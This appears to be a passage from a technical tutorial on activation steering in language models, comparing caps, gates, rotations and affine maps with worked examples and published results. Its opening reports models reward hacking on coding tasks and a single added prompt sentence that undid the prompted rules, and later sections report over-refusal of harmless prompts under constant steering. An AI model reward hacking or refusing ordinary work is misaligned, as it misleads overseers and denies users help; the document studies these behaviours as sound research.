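| Floor at 5 | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Floor at 10 | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
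| Addition of 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Addition of 16 | 3% | 83% | 68% |

Addition along the same direction clearly reduced hacking more than the floor did, possibly because a floor does nothing to tokens already above it, while addition pushes those further too. Caps and floors can't be ranked here because they used different directions.

The best result came from another vector, which the team trained by optimisation to make honest sentences more likely and hacking sentences less likely. Adding it at a strength of 16 eliminated hacking, with 92% of submissions honest and 82% of the original problems solved. A version trained for use with a cap reduced hacking to between 0% and 3%, but the model solved only 63% to 70% of the original problems, so capping did not preserve more of the model's problem-solving ability for every vector.

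Moving away from hacking along the first direction also moved activations towards those typical of the end of reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from making the model more likely to finish and submit. Putting the written rules in the prompt worked about as well as steering, with 2% hacking and 77% of the original problems solved. Meek and colleagues argue that prompting is more fragile, because adding one sentence telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of the gain. But they did not test the steered model with that sentence, so this doesn't show that steering would have held up better.

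### New thresholds for a new task

The vectors from coding also reduced reward hacking on ordinary written requests, but the thresholds did not transfer because projections on the new task had a different distribution. Meek and colleagues therefore used 91 of their 400 prompts to choose new settings and tested on the other 309.

Without steering, the model hacked on 42% of these prompts. The optimised vector from the coding task reduced this to 34% with a cap and 23% with addition. A vector trained on sentences better suited to the new task did more:

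| Edit with the retrained vector | Hacked | Degenerate output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Addition of 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Addition of 28 | 6% | 11% |

This time, the stronger cap and the stronger addition both reduced hacking further but also produced more broken text. The addition of 24 led to less hacking and less broken text than the cap at −25, so a selective edit is not necessarily better.

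### A gate with its own detector

A cap uses the same direction to detect a problem and to correct it. A gate can separate detection from correction, which helps when the best sign that an edit is needed differs from the property being edited. For example, a model should refuse a request because it is harmful, but harmfulness and refusal may have different directions, so a gate could detect harmfulness and then edit along the refusal direction.

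Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a *condition vector* c for detection and a *behaviour vector* v for the edit:

h' = h + g·sv, where g = 1 if the similarity between h and c passes a threshold θ, and g = 0 otherwise.

They measure similarity as the cosine between h and the projection of h onto c. This works out as |c·h| divided by the lengths of c and h, so it ignores the sign of the projection. If we use the concept direction of the worked example as c, the similarities are 0.38 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.60 for C. A threshold of 0.5 would pick out C, but no threshold could separate A from B, even though their projections are −5 and 5. (In practice the team also passes the projection through a squashing function, which makes this symmetry approximate.)

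The method checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, the method adds the behaviour vector for every token of the reply. This takes little compute, but a reply that turns harmful halfway through cannot trigger the edit.

A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. The search maximises the F1 score, which balances catching harmful prompts against avoiding false alarms. Useful thresholds differed greatly between models, lying between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr.

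Lee and colleagues tested the gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Here are four of their seven models, with the refusal rate on harmful prompts first and on harmless prompts second:

| Model | No steering | Constant addition | Gated addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% / 0% | 100% / 96% | 91% / 2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% / 1% | 98% / 92% | 83% / 2% |
| Zephyr Beta | 36% / 0% | 99% / 95% | 88% / 7% |
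| Danube 3 Chat | 46% / 1% | 77% / 46% | 70% / 2% |

Constant addition made the first three models refuse nearly everything. The gate prevented almost all of the needless refusals, but also some of the wanted ones.

We can estimate the gate's errors from these figures if we assume that the model refuses at the unsteered rate when the gate stays off and at the constant-addition rate when it triggers. For Hermes 2 Pro, we estimate that the gate misses about 19% of harmful prompts and wrongly triggers on about 1.5% of harmless ones.

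Whether such errors are acceptable depends on how common harmful prompts are. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, this gate would raise about 15 false alarms per 1,000 prompts and catch, on average, less than one harmful prompt. That is still far better than refusing almost every prompt, but the gate would be wrong most of the times it opened.

False alarms may also be more common in practice, because the harmless prompts in the test were easy to tell apart from harmful ones. They were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to a single subject, the restriction worked better for subjects whose wording was further from the rest. For instance, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other prompts more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions.

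Later methods use different detectors and responses. *AltSteer* (2026) describes AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and SafeSwitch, which uses a trained probe to decide when to intervene.

### Scaling the strength for each token

An on-off gate treats a borderline case the same way as a blatant one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, let the gate take any value from 0 to 1, and compute it separately for every token and layer:

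h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h), where g = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here T is any steering operator, and w and b come from a classifier. The activation stays nearly unchanged when g is near 0 and gets almost the full edit when g is near 1. If T is addition, the formula becomes h' = h + gsv.

In the worked example, if w·h + b equals p − 6 and the full edit subtracts 4, the gate is nearly 0 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.95 for C, so the projections become about −5.0, 3.9 and 5.2. Unlike the on-off gate, this gate has no jump and keeps the activations in order. A larger subtraction or a steeper gate would change the order of some activations again.

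To reduce toxic text, the team trained a classifier for each layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. Nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, so they trained each classifier on the average activation of each sentence and then applied it to single tokens.

For a fair comparison, they found the lowest toxicity each method could reach while perplexity rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%:

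| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Addition with dynamic scaling | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Dynamic scaling made addition more effective in all three models while doing about the same damage. It also improved two other steering methods. Lee and colleagues' on-off gate beat constant addition in the two Qwen models but did much worse in Gemma, so making an edit conditional doesn't always help.

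The team also compared two other methods that adapt to the input. MERA sets the edit's strength according to the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation designed to leave harmless inputs almost unchanged. Neither did as well as addition with dynamic scaling in any of the three models.

The method depends on the classifier. If a straight boundary can't separate toxic from harmless activations, the classifier's outputs stay near 0.5, and every token gets about half the usual edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this as a safe failure, because the result is ordinary steering at reduced strength. But the edit would no longer be selective, and the user might not notice.

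### Zeroing a feature is already conditional

Switching off a sparse autoencoder feature by clamping it to zero acts as a gated edit. It subtracts fⱼdⱼ, the feature's value times its decoder vector, so it changes nothing when the feature is inactive. The encoder's output, fⱼ, determines both whether the edit happens and how strong it is.

In one special case, zeroing a feature is exactly a cap. If the encoder's weights equal dⱼ and its constant is −6, then fⱼ = max(0, p − 6), where p is the projection onto dⱼ. Zeroing the feature subtracts fⱼ from the projection, which caps it at 6. The worked example would give −5, 5 and 6. In real autoencoders, the detector and the edit usually use different directions.

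Only clamping to zero is conditional in this way, because any other value also changes activations where the feature is inactive.

Projection removal also depends on the activation, since it subtracts more when the projection is larger. Meek and colleagues describe it as "self-gating". But it changes every activation whose projection isn't exactly zero, whereas an encoder with a suitable threshold would leave all ordinary activations without the concept unchanged.

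Zeroing a feature edits only the tokens where the feature is active, while adding a constant vector edits every token, which complicates comparisons between the two. Suppose a feature for toxic language is inactive on every token of a mathematics test. Zeroing it cannot change the score, even if the edit does damage when the feature is active. If adding a constant vector lowers the score, the reason may be that zeroing made no edits, not that the autoencoder found a better direction.

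How safe zeroing appears also depends on how well the encoder detects the concept. If the encoder often fires on unrelated text, zeroing will disturb that text. If it misses many cases, zeroing will do little damage but leave much of the unwanted behaviour in place.

A fairer test would apply both edits only where the feature is active. One could also measure the damage only on text that activates the feature. Comparing a zeroed feature with a cap along a difference-of-means direction would also be informative, because both would leave most ordinary activations unchanged.

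## Rescaling and rotating activations

Multiplying the projection by a constant k, instead of adding a constant to it, gives

h' = h + (k − 1)pv.

A k above 1 amplifies the component along v, a k between 0 and 1 weakens it, and k = 0 removes it, which is projection removal. Wehner and colleagues cite a method by Chu and co-authors (2024) that adds the component to the activation a second time, which is equivalent to k = 2.

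This formula treats zero as the point where the concept is absent. A positive projection becomes more positive and a negative one more negative, so a token on the far side of zero moves further from the concept. If "absent" corresponds to a reference point p₀ instead, the scaling should start from there:

h' = h + (k − 1)(p − p₀)v.

With k = 1.5, the two versions have these effects on the worked example:

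| Activation | No edit | Scaled around 0 | Scaled around 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| B | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 9 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

Scaling around zero takes B almost to 8, the average for examples with the concept, while scaling around 4 barely moves it. The two results always differ by (1 − k)p₀, which is −2 here, so adding a fixed vector to the first result gives the second.

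Both versions widen the gap between A and B from 10 to 15, whereas addition would leave it at 10 and a clamp would reduce it to 0. Scaling is therefore useful for exaggerating distinctions the model already makes. It works poorly for introducing a concept, because an activation at the reference point doesn't move no matter how large k is.

### Scaling attention heads

One can also scale the output of a whole component, such as an attention head. If a head adds a vector c to the residual stream, multiplying its output by k changes the stream by (k − 1)c. This method needs a list of the heads that matter for the behaviour, but no concept direction. However, it scales everything the head contributes, including information unrelated to the concept.

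SADI-HEAD (Wang et al., 2024) is more fine-grained. It multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by its own input-dependent factor. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) compared it with two addition methods on truthfulness. SADI-HEAD did about as well as addition on multiple-choice questions and slightly better in free text.

### Conceptors: shrinking each direction by a different amount

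Projection removal multiplies one direction by 0 and all the others by 1. A *conceptor* is a matrix that can scale directions by factors between 0 and 1, so Wehner and colleagues call editing with one a soft projection. They describe a method by Postmus and Abreu (2024) that treats a concept as a fuzzy cluster of activations instead of a single direction.

To build a conceptor, one collects activations on examples of the concept and averages the matrices hhᵀ to get a matrix R. The conceptor is

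C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

and the edit is h' = Ch. Here I is the identity matrix, and α, called the aperture, sets how much the conceptor lets through. Along each principal axis of R, the edit multiplies the activation by q/(q + α⁻²), where q is the average squared projection of the examples onto that axis. With α = 1, the factors are:

| Average squared projection q | Factor |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
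| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 |

C leaves activations almost unchanged in directions where the examples are large and shrinks them towards zero in directions where the examples are small. I − C does the reverse, which gives a gradual form of removal.

A conceptor can capture a concept that needs several directions, and it accounts for correlations between them. However, R also contains directions in which activations are large on any text, and the conceptor preserves those just as well. A large q therefore means that a direction is prominent in examples of the concept, but the direction may not distinguish them from other examples.

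### From scaling to rotation

Scaling the projection by k changes an activation's length unless k is 1 or −1. Multiplying by −1 reflects the activation through the flat surface perpendicular to v, so A's projection goes from −5 to 5 and A's length stays at 13. Pham and Nguyen (2024) use a reflection like this in Householder pseudo-rotation, which Wehner and colleagues also describe. A probe identifies activations on the undesired side of a boundary, the method reflects them to the other side, and a small neural network then adjusts their angle.

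A true rotation can stop at any angle. To give an activation a chosen angle θ to v while keeping its length, one sets

h' = |h|(cos θ v + sin θ r/|r|).

The edited activation stays in the plane that contains h and v, so r keeps its direction but changes its length. *Matched addition* reaches the same angle by adding whatever multiple of v is needed, and leaves r alone. Here are both edits for a target cosine of 0.6, or about 53°:

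| Activation | Rotation: projection, remainder, length | Matched addition: projection, remainder, length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8, 10.4, 13 | 9, 12, 15 |
| B | 7.8, 10.4, 13 | 9, 12, 15 |
| C | 9, 12, 15 | 9, 12, 15 |

C already has a cosine of 0.6, so neither edit changes it. Rotation raises B's projection to 7.8 and shrinks its remainder from 12 to 10.4 to keep the length at 13. Matched addition leaves the remainder at 12, so the length grows to 15.

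Matched addition is a clamp whose value depends on the remainder's length. The angle depends only on the ratio of the projection to the remainder, so a cosine of 0.6 requires the projection to be three quarters of the remainder's length. All three remainders here have length 12, so all three projections become 9. An activation with a remainder of length 20 would get a projection of 15.

### Angular steering: rotation in a fixed plane

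Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that rotation removes the need to tune a coefficient for each layer. Activations grow longer from layer to layer, so an addition that is large early in the network can be negligible later, but a 60° rotation is equally large at every layer. They also point out that the normalisation before each attention and feed-forward step discards length anyway.

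Their method rotates every activation in one plane that they choose in advance. They compute a difference of means at each normalisation step and use the candidate most similar to the others as v. The second axis, b, is the first principal component of all the candidates, adjusted to be perpendicular to v. If m is the part of h that lies in this plane, the edit is

h' = h − m + |m|(cos θ v + sin θ b).

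Everything outside the plane stays the same. Inside it, the activation keeps its length but now points at angle θ, which can be anything from 0° to 360°.

This θ is an angle within the plane, and it generally differs from the angle between h and v. Suppose that the remainders of A, B and C all lie outside the plane. The parts inside it then have lengths 5, 5 and 9, and rotation gives these projections:

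| Target angle in the plane | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 60° | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | −5 | −5 | −9 |

Even at 0°, the setting closest to v, B and C are no further along v than before. Angular steering can't make the projection longer than the part of the activation inside the plane, whereas addition has no such limit. A and B also become identical at every angle, because the formula uses the length of that part but not its starting direction.

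Vu and Nguyen tested the method on refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating activations in steps of 10°. Each model refused most on one arc of the circle and least on the opposite arc. In between, it often redirected the user instead of refusing outright. Rotation affected Gemma 2 9B the least. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters.

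Rotating every activation made the two 3-billion-parameter models produce incoherent text over much of the circle, and refusal phrases sometimes appeared in other languages. An *adaptive* version rotates only activations with a positive projection onto v. It kept perplexity much closer to normal, and scores on six small benchmarks stayed near their usual levels at most angles, except for Qwen 2.5 3B, whose scores dropped at angles between 160° and 280°. The adaptive rule is a gate with a threshold of zero, so it would leave A unchanged and rotate B and C.

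### Selective steering: rotation at some layers

*Selective Steering* uses the same kind of plane but rotates activations only at layers where the average projections for examples with and without the concept have opposite signs. The reasoning is that other layers don't yet represent the concept clearly, so rotating there causes damage without adding control.

The method was tested on refusal in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On the main measure, it controlled refusal at least as well as both versions of angular steering in every model. The difference in side effects was larger. Each method used the angle that gave it the most control, and the table shows the percentage of 100 mathematics problems each model then solved:

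| Model | No steering | Rotation at all layers | Adaptive rotation | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 64 | 88 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 0 | 8 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 0 | 93 | 93 |

The paper attributes the improvement partly to preserving length, arguing that angular steering's formula does not. That argument looks mistaken. The formula replaces m with a vector of the same length in the same plane and leaves the part outside the plane unchanged, so the total length stays the same. The paper's supporting example is that a setting of 0° changes activations. That is true, but only because angular steering rotates *to* an angle, whereas selective steering rotates *by* one.

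Rotating activations by an angle preserves the differences in angle between them, much as addition preserves differences in projection, while rotating them to an angle erases those differences, as a clamp does. The paper reports that performance drops sharply without either its layer selection or its own rotation formula. If the code matches the printed formulas, the drop without the rotation formula probably comes from this distinction and not from length.

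The rule for choosing layers also assumes that zero is a sensible dividing point between the two groups. In the worked example, the averages are 4 and 8, both above zero, so selective steering would skip that layer even if the groups were perfectly separated. Measuring both averages from their midpoint would avoid this, but every layer would then pass, so choosing layers would require a different measure of how well the groups separate.

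### Spherical steering: rotation towards the concept

Spherical steering, the method You and colleagues propose, rotates each activation in its own plane, the one that contains h and v. It therefore has no built-in limit on how close to v the activation can get. A setting t between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of the angle to remove. With t = 0.5, the angles halve:

| Activation | Angle to v | Projection |
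|---|---|---|
| A | 113° → 56° | −5 → 7.2 |
| B | 67° → 34° | 5 → 10.8 |
| C | 53° → 27° | 9 → 13.4 |

The activations furthest from v turn the most, but they stay in the same order. At t = 1, all three would point along v and have no remainder.

A gate sets t separately for each activation. It computes the cosine between h and v, multiplies it by a constant κ, and converts the result to a score:

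δ = −tanh(κ cos θ).

The score δ is near 1 for activations that point away from v and near −1 for those that point towards it. If δ is below a threshold β, the activation stays unchanged; above it, t rises with δ up to a maximum strength α. With κ = 20, a value from a later study, the scores are almost exactly 1 for A and −1 for B and C. Only A would rotate, so in practice this gate is close to a test of whether the projection is negative.

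You and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA. The first score for each model is the average of three multiple-choice measures, and the second is the same true × informative score for free text as in the tests of inference-time intervention:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 / 48.2 | 39.2 / 74.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 42.1 / 38.9 | 46.3 / 76.9 |
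| Inference-time intervention | 42.0 / 40.3 | 43.1 / 67.8 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 / 49.7 | 43.2 / 68.0 |
| Scaling of attention heads | 41.7 / 51.2 | 41.7 / 69.1 |
| Spherical steering | 53.2 / 54.6 | 51.6 / 77.8 |

Spherical steering scored highest throughout, with a large lead on multiple-choice questions. It also raised Llama's accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, from 83% to 95%, while contrastive activation addition reached 84%.

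These figures compare a gated rotation with ungated additions, so some of the advantage may come from the gate. You et al. ran two comparisons without it. In the first, rotation still beat the addition methods on multiple choice. In the second, they set rotation and addition to strengths that reduced the variety in the model's activations by the same amount, and rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher. The gate clearly mattered in free text, though. In Qwen, ungated rotation sharply damaged answers at strengths above 0.6, while gated rotation stayed stable up to 1.0.

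*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) had the same problem when it used gated spherical steering to compare concept directions. It matched their strengths on neutral text, but the gate opened by different amounts on the actual task, so some directions produced larger edits than others. The paper warns that its comparison of how well the directions steer therefore mixes the effects of the gate and the rotation. In a cleaner test, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) replaced the rotation in its safety method with a matched additive update, and the rotation scored higher on the main safety measure.

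Preserving length does not prevent over-steering. You and colleagues varied the maximum strength in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training:

| Maximum strength α | Multiple choice | True | Informative | True × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 38% | 96% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 59% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 86% | 43% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 46% | 97% | 12% | 11% |

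At full strength, almost all of the model's answers were true, but hardly any were informative. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising as the strength increased, so tuning the strength on multiple-choice questions alone would have picked the worst setting for free text.

### COAST: choosing where to land

Many activations can have the same length and the same angle to v. In three dimensions, they form a circle around v, like a line of latitude on a globe. In the thousands of dimensions of a real model, they form a higher-dimensional sphere. Spherical steering moves h to the nearest point on that sphere. COAST, from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, looks for the point that disturbs other features least.

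It defines the damage from moving h to h' as

(h' − h)ᵀΣ(h' − h),

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from general text. A change costs more along directions in which ordinary activations are large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions heavily. The method starts from the spherical solution and then takes small steps around the latitude, each one reducing the damage.

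Suppose that B's remainder of 12 consists of 7.2 along one feature and 9.6 along a perpendicular one. Rotation to a cosine of 0.6 shrinks both by the same proportion, to about 6.2 and 8.3. If changes to the first feature carry a far larger penalty, COAST leaves that feature at 7.2 and shrinks the second to 7.5. Both results have a projection of 7.8 and a total length of 13.

If changes in all directions are equally costly, COAST gives the same result as spherical steering. The paper tested both on refusal and averaged over target angles from 0° to 180°:

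| Model | Control: rotation → COAST | Accuracy on other tasks: rotation → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% |

The differences between COAST and plain rotation are very small, and in Qwen, COAST gave slightly less control. The paper suggests that overly large steps in the search explain the cases where plain rotation did better. COAST had up to 20 points higher accuracy than addition at the same level of control. Since plain rotation performs almost identically to COAST, most of that advantage probably comes from rotating to a target angle rather than from the weighting.

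COAST also outperformed angular steering, by up to 30 points of control. In these tests, angular steering did little harm to Gemma 2 9B but rarely changed its behaviour, as one would expect if too little of each activation lay in the fixed plane. "Selective Steering" reported very different results for the same model. Rotation at all layers destroyed the model's output, while the adaptive version controlled it well. The results of a rotation method evidently depend a lot on where and when one applies it.

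The COAST paper supports its definition of damage by showing that estimated damage predicts accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the measurements were taken at different steering strengths, and nearly any measure of edit size would rise with strength while accuracy falls. A better test would compare edits of equal size that differ in estimated damage.

The duration of steering may matter more than the choice among these operators. *One Token Can Be Enough* tested COAST and addition on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, across five tasks including safety, politeness and answer formatting. With either operator, editing only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting from it, often kept much of the control that continuous steering provides and did less damage to general ability. Steering at the start of a reply still influenced how the model formatted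 its final answer, even after a stretch of reasoning.

### Separating angle from length

The methods above differ in several ways at once, including their planes, gates and layers. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, isolated the effects of angle and length by comparing six operators under the same conditions:

| Operator | Keeps the length | Gives every token the same final angle |
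|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | no | no |
| Fixed addition, then renormalising | yes | no |
| Matched addition | no | yes |
| Rotation to a target angle | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Rotation to a target angle, then scaling the length | no | yes |

They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each combination of model, dataset and data split, they computed one difference of means from 256 pairs of examples and used it for all six operators. They edited the activations of every token at a single layer, three quarters of the way through the network.

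The experiments used target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For operators that give different tokens different angles, the strength was adjusted until the average cosine matched the target. Control was measured with each dataset's own score, fluency with perplexity on Wikipedia text, and general ability with 300 MMLU questions.

Before steering, they checked where the concepts were encoded by training linear classifiers on three versions of the same activations: the raw activations, the activations scaled to length 1, and the length alone. Here are the results for one of the sentiment datasets:

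| Model | Raw activation | Direction only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |

Across all models and datasets, discarding the activations' length changed classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. Classifying by length alone gave 45% to 58% accuracy, close to chance. Both results held even in Gemma, where lengths vary far more between prompts than in the other models. For these concepts, the information a linear classifier can use is in the activations' direction.

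Matched addition and rotation give each token exactly the same direction, but only rotation keeps the original length, so any difference in behaviour must come from length. The two performed similarly at low targets. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered MMLU accuracy further, while its effect on the target behaviour was about the same on average.

To confirm this, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a target angle and then multiplied their lengths by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The next table compares unchanged lengths with lengths increased by 20%. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the control columns show the change in each dataset's score in percentage points:

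| Target cosine | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Control, same length | Control, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the extra length reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed control only a little. It gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs at this target and in 62 of 70 at a target of 0.5. Shortening activations by 10% increased perplexity, which reached 262.5 times normal at the highest target.

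However, the largest benefit came at 0.7, which is an impractical setting. Perplexity there was still 83.5 times higher than normal, which means the model had broken down, and control was weaker than at 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.3, which achieved most of the available control, the extra length made almost no difference. The practical benefit is at around 0.5, where control was slightly higher than at 0.3 but perplexity was several times worse with or without the extra length.

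**Fixed-strength operators.** Length hardly mattered for fixed addition, since renormalising afterwards gave almost the same control and perplexity as leaving the length alone. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves length, but at high targets it raised perplexity far more than renormalised addition did, which suggests that how far each token turns matters too.

One reason may be that a fixed addition barely turns a very long activation, whereas a fixed rotation turns an activation equally far whatever its length. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a much longer activation than the other tokens. Rotating that activation may do a lot of harm that addition avoids, though the study did not test this by leaving the first token unedited.

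Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the shortest rotation puts an activation in the right place. They kept the activation's length and its angle to v fixed but turned the component perpendicular to v by 0.2 radians, about 11°. Perplexity rose by a further 22% to 23% on average. The increase was 15% to 21% for random directions and 32% to 43% for the directions along which activations vary most.

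Although COAST departs from the shortest route, this result supports its assumption about which changes are harmful, because it avoids changes along the same directions that proved most harmful here. The result may also help explain why COAST gains so little, if the shortest route is already close to the best one.

### Should steering preserve length?

The first of two arguments for preserving length is that length carries no information about the concept. You et al. found that the average lengths of activations for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer, and Aparin and Gaintseva used classifiers to extend that finding to more models and concepts. This is good evidence that steering should aim to change direction, but it doesn't show that changing the length is harmful.

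The second part is that later layers expect activations of a familiar length, so an unusual length could disrupt them. The comparison of rotation with matched addition goes against this. When the angle is large, something has to give: either the activation gets longer or its remainder shrinks. For an activation that starts at right angles to v, the trade-off is:

| Target cosine | Remainder left by rotation | Length after matched addition |
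|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 101% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 105% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 115% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 140% |

The two operators make nearly the same edit up to a cosine of about 0.3, which fits the small differences in perplexity in that range. Above 0.3, preserving the activation's length means shrinking everything else in the activation.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for this other information. That can't be the full explanation, because lengthening an activation after rotation increases the projection and the remainder by the same factor, so the remainder's share doesn't change. The next normalisation step also cancels the extra length. The extra length probably helps because it reduces the relative weight of later layers' outputs, which here are computed from a distorted input. Measuring how far the stream turns after the edit, with and without the extra length,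 would test this.

The results also suggest that spherical steering beats ordinary addition because it does two things fixed addition does not: it rotates tokens to the same cosine, and it uses a gate to leave suitable tokens alone. Preserving length is probably not the main reason, since renormalising a fixed addition brought no clear benefit. Matched addition also sets the angle for each token, and in this study it combined strong control with lower perplexity than rotation. Someone who wants to steer by angle could therefore start with matched addition, or let a rotated activation grow somewhat in length.

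The evidence for this advice is limited. Aparin and Gaintseva edited one layer at a fixed depth, and the best length might differ for an earlier layer, whose edits pass through more of the network. They computed every direction as a difference of means, and the behaviours they tested (truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity) may not be typical of more complex ones. The largest length setting they tried, 1.2, worked best at high targets, so the ideal increase could be larger. They give no rule for choosing the length in a new model or task, so it must be tuned along with the angle.

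## Matching whole distributions of activations

Adding the difference of means corrects the average activation but doesn't change the spread. If the activations for examples with the concept are closer together, or vary in different directions, the shifted activations still won't match their distribution. An affine map, h' = Wh + b, can also correct the spread, because the matrix W can stretch, shrink and mix directions before the vector b shifts the result.

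Singh and colleagues worked out which affine map changes activations least, measured by the average squared distance between h and h'. They divide activations into a *source* class, which the map edits, and a *target* class, which it leaves unchanged. To add a concept, the source is the examples without it and the target is the examples with it.

### Matching the averages

Suppose the only requirement is that the source average μ₀ ends up at the target average μ₁. The best affine map is then a plain translation:

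h' = h + (μ₁ − μ₀).

To see why, let d be the displacement of each activation. The average of d has to equal μ₁ − μ₀, whatever the map. The average squared length of d is the squared length of that average plus the variance of d around it. Nothing can reduce the first part, and the second is zero when every activation moves by the same d. (The argument doesn't depend on the map being affine, so no curved map does better either.)

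This justifies adding the full difference of means if squared distance is a reasonable measure of harm and only the averages matter. LEACE also makes the averages equal, but it isn't a translation because it must apply one map to both classes.

### Matching the spread as well

Now suppose that the source must also end up with the target's covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Let Σ₀ and Σ₁ be the covariance matrices of the source and the target, and let S be the square root of Σ₀, so that SS = Σ₀. The map is

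h' = μ₁ + W(h − μ₀), where W = S⁻¹(SΣ₁S)^½S⁻¹.

It works in five steps:

1. Subtract μ₀, which centres the source on zero.
2. Multiply by S⁻¹, after which the source varies equally in all directions.
3. Multiply by (SΣ₁S)^½, which gives it the covariance SΣ₁S.
4. Multiply by S⁻¹ again, which turns that covariance into Σ₁.
5. Add μ₁, which moves the centre to the target average.

The same formula solves a problem in *optimal transport*, the study of the most efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), this map moves one distribution onto the other with the smallest average squared distance. If the two covariances are equal, W is the identity matrix and the map reduces to addition.

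The requirements alone do not determine W, although Singh and colleagues remark that they do. In one dimension, a W of −0.5 halves the spread just as 0.5 does, but it also reverses the order of the activations. The least-change condition rules out −0.5.

### The worked example

Suppose the projections have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 without the concept, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 with it. Then S is 4, Σ₁ is 2² = 4, and W = 8/16 = 0.5, so

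p' = 8 + 0.5(p − 4).

| Activation | No edit | Addition of 4 | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 10.5 |

The affine map moves A from 2.25 standard deviations below the source average to 2.25 standard deviations below the target average. Addition leaves A 4.5 target standard deviations below the target average, where hardly any real example with the concept would lie. Addition also moves C further past the target average than the affine map does. The affine map fits the target distribution better, but its average squared change is 20, compared with 16 for addition.

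In one dimension, the map belongs to the family p' = 8 + k(p − 4). Setting k to 1 gives addition, and setting it to 0 gives a clamp at 8. Covariance matching sets k between these values, based on the data. With more dimensions, covariance matching also changes the remainder r, which addition and clamping leave unchanged.

### What the map assumes

Applying the map requires knowing each activation's class while the model runs, but real prompts have no labels. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the class, and it was 96.8% accurate. For toxicity, they edited any activation closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. In the worked example, that rule would put the boundary at 6, so C would stay at 9.

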